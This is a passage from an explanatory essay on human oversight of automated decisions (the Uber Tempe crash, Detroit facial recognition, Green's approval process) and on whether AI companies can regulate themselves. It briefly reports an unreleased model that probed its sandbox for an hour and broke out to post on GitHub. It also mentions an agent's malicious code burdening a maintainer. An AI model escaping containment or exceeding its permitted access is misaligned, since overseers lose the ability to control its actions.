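But Uber had removed most of the other safeguards. Volvo had built the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, and Uber turned it off because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In later track tests, a standard car of the same model either stopped before reaching a pedestrian dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second in case it was a false alarm or the driver took over. After that it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

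Chiodo, Müller and colleagues modelled types of human oversight and sorted its failures into five kinds, only one of which is a failure of the human overseer. The table applies their list to Tempe.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong in Tempe | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's past path each time it reclassified the object | Uber |
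| Workflow | Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera facing the driver | Uber |
| Interface | The driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet, though she was not using it just before the crash | Uber |
| Person | The driver watched her phone | The driver, and Uber by monitoring her |
| Outside circumstances | Arizona did not review the safety of such tests in advance | Arizona |

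The authorities treated Uber and the driver very differently. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019) reports that in March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and referred the driver for further investigation. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

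The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause of the collision, which the agency's chairman called "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and American law bars people from using its accident reports as evidence when they sue for damages.

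The driver had more than a little control, since she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. The moral crumple zone fits her better if the question is whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to keep watching a car that nearly always drove itself. The NTSB found that people are "very poor" at this, and called her long distraction a typical effect of relying on automation. But she chose to stream a show, which is worse than letting her attention drift, and Uber had a rule against using phones. She deserved some of the blame, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a crash that Uber had several better chances to prevent.

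Elish infers from other cases that operators are most at risk of blame just after a dramatic public accident. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor and turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The first public reports came nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame. More time doesn't always protect the operator, however, since the Tempe driver entered her plea more than five years after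 the crash.

### Could the police in Detroit have corrected the system?

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software immediately blamed the officers for how they had investigated. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the software had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that both officers could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

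The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose it returned 100 matches, and a reviewer did as well as the volunteers did on the hardest pairs, rejecting 80% of the false matches and accepting 67% of the true ones. About 19 false matches and three true ones would be left, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining suspects would be the wrong person. This is only an illustration, because the volunteers judged different software under different conditions. But it shows that even after a reviewer removes most of the false matches, most of those that remain can still be false.

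A detective can treat a match as a tip and look for separate evidence, such as an alibi, so the officers probably could have prevented this arrest. But they could not have corrected the system, because they hadn't chosen the software or set the accuracy it had to reach before the department bought it. Nor had they decided to use it almost exclusively on Black suspects, which the department's own data show was how it was used. The chief and the companies had far more say over these decisions.

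Staff who do try to correct a system may also take a personal risk. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal commentary by Htin, describes the position of a social worker with a risk score. People will blame her for ignoring the data if she overrides the score and a child dies, but they will also blame her if she follows it and it turns out to discriminate.

### Do the makers still fix the system?

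The hardest claim to test is that makers and buyers have less reason to fix a system when someone else takes the blame. Green supports it with examples, not measurements, and the evidence from Tempe is mixed.

Before the crash, Uber behaved as the argument predicts. It relied on the driver to handle emergencies, turned off Volvo's braking system, and removed the second crew member. Afterwards it made extensive changes, even though prosecutors pursued only the driver. It put two people back in each car, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a safety department. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests that the original conflict was not very hard to fix.

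A death, a federal investigation and the suspension of its tests in Arizona probably gave Uber enough reason to act. A welfare office that wrongly refuses a few hundred people rarely faces comparable pressure. If blaming the reviewer does delay repairs, it probably delays them most where the harms are small and scattered and no one pursues the matter after the reviewer apologizes.

### What people offer besides accuracy

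Suppose a woman misses the deadline for a benefit because her child was in hospital. The city's software applies the deadline correctly and rejects her application. This would not count as an error in any accuracy test, but a caseworker who heard the reason could waive the deadline.

The best defence of human decision-makers starts from cases like this. Clyde (2021) criticises human review in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, but argues that people want a human involved because they want decisions that someone can justify to them. People accept authority partly through argument and persuasion, which a more accurate score does not replace. A person who loses a hearing may still value having had one, as long as the official could have changed the decision.

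People can also treat someone as an individual, while software applies rules that its designers chose in advance. Public officials have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these duties conflict. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues against a general right to a human decision, and the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment. The two views are compatible if only some decisions need a human. But discretion allows prejudice as well as mercy, and the result may depend on which official a person gets.

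An official can also answer for a decision, which software can't. A manager can question her and a court can overrule her. This accountability is valuable, but it also makes her useful as a moral crumple zone. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on whether she had real control over the decision. A caseworker can fairly be asked to justify a waiver she granted, but making her justify a score whose basis she could not see, at the end of an eight-hour shift of such scores, mostly protects whoever bought the software.

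Finally, people can notice problems that no designer foresaw, as the Allegheny County screeners seem to have done when a fault corrupted their risk scores. This benefit is closer to accuracy than the others because it involves catching errors, though ones too rare or strange to show up in an average.

Human review can be worth having even if it adds errors, because it can let people give their reasons, treat them as individuals and make someone answer for the decision. How many extra errors these benefits justify depends on the decision. A patient wants only the right answer from a brain scan and has no reasons to give the radiologist, so being heard matters less there than in a custody case, where a parent who may lose a child has a great deal to say.

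These benefits do little to justify having a reviewer approve 1,000 files a day without meeting anyone. She hears no reasons and knows only what her screen shows about the applicants. In-Mind warns that patients may trust a treatment plan because they believe the doctor can explain or change it when the doctor can do neither. A city that cared about these benefits could let the software approve straightforward applications and give staff time to talk to everyone the software proposed to refuse. Staff would then not be checking the software's approvals for mistakes, so the city would need to audit a sample of them.

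### Green's two stages

Green would replace reliance on the reviewer with two stages of institutional oversight. An agency would first write a report justifying the system it wants to use. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency couldn't use the system without their approval.

The report must first show that the system is suitable. Green would rule out some uses, such as police use of facial recognition. For the rest, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software has passed rigorous tests on the task, is open to inspection, and meets a higher standard where mistakes would do more harm.

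| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | People decide, with help from software only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy software | Software decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from software only if research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the report must also include evidence that the people can do the job. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would use the system. Once the system is in use, the agency would record how staff respond to it, for example to see whether they override it more often for one racial group.

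For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

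The evidence would be hard to collect. If a city's software is wrong in 2% of cases, a trial with 1,000 ordinary cases would contain only about 20 errors. If reviewers catch 10 of them, their true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the city would need about 96 errors, or about 4,800 cases. The city could plant errors instead, but reviewers who see errors often may be more alert than they would be in their normal work.

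Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose checks that would suit both the trial and the later monitoring. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is officially in charge but can't exercise independent judgment. To detect it, an organisation would measure the time spent per case, how many planted errors reviewers catch, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. It would also name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system and decide in advance what failure rate would make it stop. The paper doesn't test this framework, but an agency could start on most of these measures quickly.

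Green's plan also faces political objections. Council members may not understand the evidence, and a majority may approve software that mainly harms a minority. Green admits that the problem of involving the public properly remains unsolved. The plan covers only government, so it would do nothing about private lenders or employers. It also holds new software to a much higher standard than the officials who decide now, though nobody has tested them and their error rates may be worse. Green replies that an agency can still reform in other ways if the software is rejected. That is true, but an agency that has spent a year failing to get approval may not attempt other reforms.

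### Permits, duties and lawsuits

The NTSB recommended a process for self-driving cars similar to Green's first stage. It wanted Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for handling inattentive drivers, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before the state issued a permit. This would be faster than a public vote, and the experts would be able to judge the plans. But experts have no special authority to decide whether the residents of Tempe should share their streets with experimental cars.

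The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the builder of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, though these don't yet apply. Htin wants courts to enforce such duties through the law of negligence. A common test in American law, the Learned Hand formula, treats a party as negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second crew member costs $60,000 a year per car and removes a one-in-100 chance each year of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, which is more than the precaution costs, so leaving out the second crew member is negligent. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is only $10,000, and leaving out the second crew member is not negligent.

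Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is a human reviewer. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, doctors cannot verify those patterns however much effort they make. Htin therefore wants courts to ask what the hospital and the developer did. The hospital would have to design the work around what people can do and train staff for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that it followed a recognised safety standard, and courts would presume negligence if it could not explain the harm or prove compliance. Both would have to keep monitoring the system and report failures to a shared database, which would also make P easier to estimate.

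Proof that a developer followed a standard could become as empty a formality as the human in the loop. Texas already shields developers from liability if they comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and a company may produce the required documents without doing as much to reduce the risk. Strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm from a defect whether or not it was careless, would avoid this problem and give the maker less reason to blame the reviewer. Htin rejects strict liability as a tax on innovation that could strangle open-source development, and as a poor fit for products that change after sale. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if a system is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to show how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did unless the developer proves otherwise.

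Lawsuits can be brought against private companies, which Green's plan does not cover, and they need no one's prior approval. But they come after the harm, and only if the victim knows about it and can afford to sue. Someone who wrongly loses a month's benefits may meet neither condition. For decisions like this, testing and approval beforehand are likely to protect people better, while liability is better suited to rarer and larger harms such as the one in Tempe.

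### One premise, two rules

Google and Green both doubt that reviewers can do what the rules expect of them, and they agree on what to do in one part of Green's table. When a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, Green would let the software decide, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

Google and Green disagree about the burden of proof. Google would leave the assessment to the organisation that uses the system. Green presumes that people should keep making the decisions until an agency has published evidence for the change and won approval. Without good evidence about either the software or the staff, an organisation could still choose the software under Google's approach, but not under Green's.

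Google and Green also disagree about whether accuracy can justify every use. Both have written of red lines, but Google means decisions in which a person must take part, while Green means uses that no human involvement could make acceptable. If the Detroit software were right 96% of the time instead of wrong 96% of the time, Google's objection would largely disappear, but Green's would remain.

If a city's software checked applicants' incomes against a fixed limit more accurately than its caseworkers did, Google and Green would probably both accept it without a reviewer for each case, though Green would first require published tests and the council's approval. If the software instead decided which families deserved emergency help, Google would still start by comparing its results with the caseworkers'. Green would leave the decision to people, and let the software advise them only if it was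 trustworthy and trials showed that it helped.

A maker that stops relying on a driver in emergencies does not necessarily take the blame, either. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project changed direction after deciding it could not solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in an emergency. Between 2015 and 2017, its test cars had a surprising number of rear-end collisions, for which the company blamed other drivers in its public records. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that the drivers behind misjudged what they would do. If so, those drivers took the blame for collisions that the test cars helped cause.

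## Why self-regulation is called necessary but not sufficient

Under self-regulation, a company decides for itself how it uses AI, whereas public votes, permits and lawsuits give people outside the company a say. Many arrangements fall in between, and they are easiest to tell apart by who writes the rules, who checks whether companies follow them, and who punishes companies that break them.

### Who writes, checks and punishes

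| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy (Google's AI Principles) | The company | The company | The company |
| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | The member companies | The member companies | Nobody with legal power |
| Co-regulation (FINRA, for American stockbrokers) | An industry-funded body, with a government agency's approval | That body, under the agency's supervision | That body, the agency and the courts |
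| Statute (EU AI Act) | Lawmakers | Public authorities | Public authorities and courts |

When Google Cloud turned down products that rate people's creditworthiness, it was regulating itself in all three ways. If its staff had ignored the company's principles, only Google could have done anything about it.

Competing AI companies can share the work of self-regulation through an industry body, but this adds little enforcement power. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, compares the Frontier Model Forum with FINRA, which regulates American brokerages. By April 2026, every major developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) except xAI had joined the forum. But no law requires companies to join, and no agency supervises the forum. By contrast, a brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA can fine its members,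 suspend them or bar them permanently, and they can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then to a federal court.

Real arrangements don't always fit one row of the table. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The external auditor goes beyond what most company policies offer. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company would not break the law by failing its audit.

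The EU's code of practice for frontier models has more official backing. Developers choose whether to sign it, but the European Commission approved it, and signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a safety framework, but the developers write it themselves. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, calls this "grading their own homework". Even under the AI Act, private bodies write the technical standards, and Thomas notes that their members come mostly from industry.

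"Self-regulation is not enough" can mean that outsiders should help write the rules, check compliance, or punish violations. A company can sincerely welcome an outside auditor and still want to write the rules that the auditor applies.

### The case for "necessary"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet. One of its conflicting instructions was to post a result on GitHub, and it broke out to do so. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A regulator would probably have learned of the problem only from OpenAI, because the company was still testing the model internally.

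Developers usually know about their systems' faults first. Thomas points out that the details of training and safety tests are trade secrets or exist only in employees' heads, and that government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them. But Google points out that others hold some of the relevant knowledge, including a system's intended use. When a city uses welfare software, for example, the city rather than the developer knows which families depend on its answers.

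Law is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares politicians with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The AI Act's human oversight rules, for example, will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and ChatGPT came out less than two years into that period. Until a law applies, a company's own rules may be the only specific ones. In 2018, Microsoft turned down some customers' requests for facial recognition because it saw too great a risk to human rights (Microsoft, *Facial recognition technology*, 2018).

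Finally, no regulator can watch every decision, such as each video YouTube removes. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion, but it could hardly supervise the employees of its more than 3,000 member firms itself. Its rules instead cover how the firms supervise them. An AI law would similarly depend on engineers following company procedure when a test result looks wrong.

Companies sometimes conclude more from these arguments than they justify. Inside knowledge and the sheer number of decisions mean that a company needs internal controls even under the strictest law, but not that it should write its own rules. The slowness of law does support company-written rules, but only until something better is available, and supervised rules can also change quickly. For example, minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

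### Competition as a two-company game

The best-known argument that self-regulation is insufficient is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing similar AI systems. If one spends longer on testing, it releases its product later and loses customers to a careless rival that releases early. Each cell in the table gives company A's profit, followed by company B's.

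| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is careless | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 2 by being careful and 3 by being careless. A therefore earns more by being careless, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both are careless and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

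Google's Sundar Pichai reasoned similarly in March 2023, after an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When an interviewer asked why he couldn't just email Google's engineers and tell them to pause, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He added that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*).

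A government can change the game by punishing carelessness. A company gains 2 by being careless when its rival is careful, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. That penalty also deters carelessness when the rival is careless, because the gain is then only 1. A smaller penalty may leave one company careful while the other takes advantage of it. If the penalty is 1.5, a company still does better by being careless when its rival is careful (6.5 against 6), but does better by being careful when its rival is careless (2 against 1.5).

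The expected penalty is the chance of detection, p, multiplied by the fine, F:

p × F > 2

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 8. That is more than a careless company earns even in its best year, so it might not be able to pay. With a 5% chance, the fine must exceed 40. Wrongly fining careful companies also raises the required fine. If the regulator catches 25% of careless companies but also fines 5% of careful ones, being careful lowers a company's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 10.

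A supervised industry body may still set penalties too low to secure compliance. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Detection can also fail. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

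### What the game leaves out

The profits in the table are invented, and different ones could give a different answer. Customer demand, for example, could change them. If customers paid a careful company 2.5 more, it would earn 8.5 against a careful rival, compared with 8 if it were careless. Against a careless rival, it would earn 4.5, compared with 3 if it were careless. Being careful would then be more profitable even without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes this as Anthropic's strategy, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

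Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is winning the commercial race, so its emphasis on safety has not ruined it. But Anthropic also dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas attributes this to competition, and says OpenAI cut its pre-release safety testing for the same reason. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has said Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

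Companies also meet more than once. Suppose each stays careful until the other is careless, and is then careless for good. A company that breaks ranks gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If it values profit in the next round at w times profit now, and discounts each further round by the same factor, staying careful pays when

3w / (1 − w) > 2, or w > 0.4

So two companies that care even moderately about the future could restrain each other without a regulator, provided each could quickly see what the other was doing and neither expected to win so large a lead that later rounds of competition stopped mattering. AI developers often do expect such a lead. Competition law also restricts what rivals may agree. More companies would make restraint harder still, since one careless newcomer could lead all the others to abandon it.

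A good reputation can attract customers, staff and investors, and a scandal can drive them away. But people can reward only the safety work they can see, and a company may find it cheaper to advertise that work than to do more of it.

Regulators cannot bind some rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the objection that slowing American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei partly accepts this objection and has written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. An American rule could bind a foreign company that wanted American customers, but it would not stop a foreign government from building a system for its own use.

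The game's assumption that a company never shows restraint to its own disadvantage is too strong. In September 2026, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a real delay in a fast race, but it is far shorter than the pause Pichai was asked about, and Anthropic still says it wants a law.

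### Harm to outsiders and promises nobody can check

The table includes only the companies' profits. The maintainer who had to deal with an agent's malicious code in July 2026 was neither a customer of Anthropic nor part of the government test. A company has little commercial reason to spend money protecting people in that position.

The gap is widest for the largest harms. Thomas argues that developers will discount a catastrophe because they could not pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk because refusing would be more profitable, even though the refusal would be negligent under the Learned Hand formula.

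A company can also withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its guarantee and Google with its pledge on weapons. Sometimes this is sensible, because a rule for last year's models may not suit this year's. But the company approves the change itself, whereas under co-regulation it would have to persuade an agency.

Even a company that keeps its promises has trouble proving it. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test their models by having people try to make them misbehave. Griffin (2023), a vice president at Firefox maker Mozilla, welcomed this promise in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* but warned that such tests are worth less if no independent expert confirms the results.

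Outsiders often learn about problems from employees, whom a company can dismiss. In 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. They fear that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. Because they are in a dispute with OpenAI, their account of its motives calls for some caution, but their argument that safety staff need outside experts doesn't depend on those motives. If a company controls both the evidence and the people who understand it, outsiders have no good way to tell whether it is safe or just keeping quiet about its problems.

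### The authority to decide

Some people would object to self-regulation even if every developer were careful, honest and open to inspection, because they believe certain choices are not a company's to make.

Brookings' *Why the government must help shape the future of AI*, a 2018 policy brief, gives the example of a child who runs in front of a car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Swerving may save the child but kill the driver. The right choice may depend on whether there are two children, or whether the driver's own child is in the back seat. A human driver reacts in an instant, but the maker of a self-driving car has to settle such trade-offs in advance, for everyone on the road. The brief argues that carmakers are not entitled to do this alone, and that the answers should reflect public debate.

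Amodei made a similar admission about AI in general on American television in November 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as being "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

This argument applies to fewer cases than the one about competition. How often a company backs up its servers, for example, does not need a public vote. The argument is strongest where people disagree about values and cannot avoid the result, as with police surveillance or the rules a car follows on a public road. It also supports public decisions only where the public process is reasonably open, because an agency that copied the industry's preferred rule without debate would have little more authority than the industry.

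### The companies' own statements

The 2018 Brookings brief called self-regulation a "necessary component" of ethical guidance for AI, but not a sufficient one, before Google used the same formula. It cited Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president, in support.

In July 2018, Smith asked the American government to regulate facial recognition, which Microsoft sold. Microsoft called decisions by technology companies "an inadequate substitute for decision making by the public and its representatives". It also made the competition argument that if only some companies changed their practices, governments could keep buying from the others. Smith returned to the subject in a speech on 6 December 2018 (transcript in Brookings, 2018). An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2018) quotes the call for "a floor of responsibility" to prevent a race to the bottom. Eleven days after the speech, Microsoft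 (2018) set out six principles for its own work on facial recognition. It was regulating itself while asking for a law, as the view that self-regulation is "necessary but not sufficient" would recommend.

By April 2023, Google had publicly called self-regulation "vital" but "not enough". In June 2026, it repeated Pichai's 2023 line that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well", and asked for a body like FINRA that could make binding rules for frontier AI. The next month, the heads of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. They agreed on independent testing but disagreed about the government's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

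On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote of Anthropic's proposals that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They warned, as VandeHei and Allen report, that even a perfectly designed system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In an interview published that week, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation".

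These companies know their own systems and incentives better than anyone, so their doubts about their ability to restrain themselves are significant. They may also have other reasons for expressing those doubts. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slower pace might help them avoid a crackdown on terms they dislike, and Sacks calls Anthropic's plan "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to serve the companies they cover. The two-company game works the same way whatever the companies' motives, so lawmakers have reason to accept the diagnosis. But those possible motives are a reason not to accept the companies' remedy automatically.

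### The view that self-regulation is enough

Trump defended the September accord by saying that companies "understand that they have to self-police". The accord left open whether the government would turn its steps into law "over time". On this view, companies already have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and lawmakers can wait to see whether voluntary steps work before writing rules that may soon be out of date.

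A more modest version relies on existing law. For everyday products such as chatbots, Google sees no need for a new regulatory regime, because anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, though it would amend some laws. This is persuasive for familiar harms, such as a lender's software discriminating against applicants, where a court can order the lender to pay. But courts and agencies punish violations of existing law, so relying on it is not self-regulation. Existing law also mostly acts after the harm, which is little use when nobody could repair or pay for the damage.

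Others think new rules would themselves do harm. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued in 2025 that the regulation Amodei wanted would reduce competition, which would harm consumers and even AI security. Sacks makes the same argument from the cost of compliance. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if it takes in $10 billion, but half if it takes in $10 million. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions in computing power, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry. That reply works for rules that apply only to frontier developers, but not for rules that also cover smaller firms.

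In a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Koonin argues that problems of verification and self-interest limit any system for governing AI, including one run by the state. An inspector may not understand a model any better than a customer does, and a government may want a powerful system for its own purposes. The weaknesses of self-regulation alone therefore do not show that state regulation would do better. State regulation has to add something that companies lack, such as a right to inspect or a penalty large enough to deter companies.

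### The view that it is not even necessary

Other critics reject the claim that self-regulation is necessary. Griffin calls the 2023 commitments a "handshake agreement" without penalties, and sees them as the kind of deflection that technology companies have used for decades. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* reports a similar position from Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, three American nonprofits that titled their own proposals "Zero Trust". Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that voluntary safeguards weaken wherever vast sums are at stake, and cite tobacco, gambling and finance.

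Defenders of self-regulation often cite the professions as a precedent. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, says that lawyers and doctors regulate themselves effectively in many countries. But in the United States, state supreme courts oversee the bar associations, as Google itself points out when it offers them as a model. This arrangement is closer to co-regulation than to a company's promise to regulate itself.

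Wong also warns that industry's voluntary rules can become law with the companies' priorities built in. This may have happened with the state laws on safety frameworks, since Google says most frontier developers already had such frameworks. But the same laws are evidence against the claim that voluntary rules only cause delay, because a state can more easily require a practice that companies already follow, and can tighten the requirement later.

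It is hard to test whether voluntary promises delay binding ones. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and nine weeks after the White House accord, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, but Congress might have done just as little without the accord.

The game shows why critics worry about self-regulation. A promise to be careful changes none of the payoffs in the table, so a company still gains by being careless. If the promise also persuades lawmakers to delay a penalty greater than 2, the public is worse off than if no promise had been made. But the critics' argument applies only to promises that replace law. It is no reason to abandon internal tests and controls, and a law could require these and punish companies that neglect them.

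## How voluntary commitments have held up

In the two-company game, a company breaks its promise as soon as doing so benefits it. Real companies might behave better, and by December 2026 some had made their promises long enough ago for outsiders to check whether they had kept them.

A voluntary commitment has succeeded if outsiders can tell whether the company kept it, if the company kept it even when that was expensive, and if the company would not have done the same thing without it. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would work on "advancing AI safety research", which is hard to check because almost any research would count. A promise to test a model for specific dangers is easier to check, but the tests may be cheap, and the company may have been going to run them anyway. The effect of a promise on a company's conduct is the hardest part to prove, because nobody can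 observe what the company would have done otherwise.

### Responsible Care

Other industries have made voluntary commitments for longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the American chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to pollute less and run safer plants. Until 2002, members did not need outside certification, and the programme had no penalties for those that fell short.

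In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for differences in plant size and products. Duke Chronicle (2002) reports that members got better at controlling pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain "without explicit sanctions".

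Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three reasons why self-regulation programmes fail. A heavy polluter gains more from a respectable label than a clean company does, so the worst polluters may be the keenest to join (adverse selection). Once they have the label, they can relax their efforts (moral hazard). Companies that never join still benefit when the industry's reputation improves (free riding).

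The comparison can't fully show whether membership made companies complacent or companies that were already slow to improve joined for the label. Either way, the label gave people living near a chemical plant a poor guide to how fast the plant was getting cleaner.

The programme later became stricter and is the best example here of self-regulation improving. The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes how it gained mandatory compliance and auditing, although it may have begun as an attempt to "head off an avalanche of regulation". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise, and cites a federal government report that credits them. He finds that successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of law to discipline their members, and often have third parties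 check compliance. King is partly judging the effect of his own work, and it is easier to document stricter rules than a fall in air pollution. But his explanation fits the programme's earlier failure, when members faced no outside checks or penalties.

### The White House commitments

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point for a question only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

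The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had had only about five months since signing. The averages hide large differences between the promises:

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence of it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
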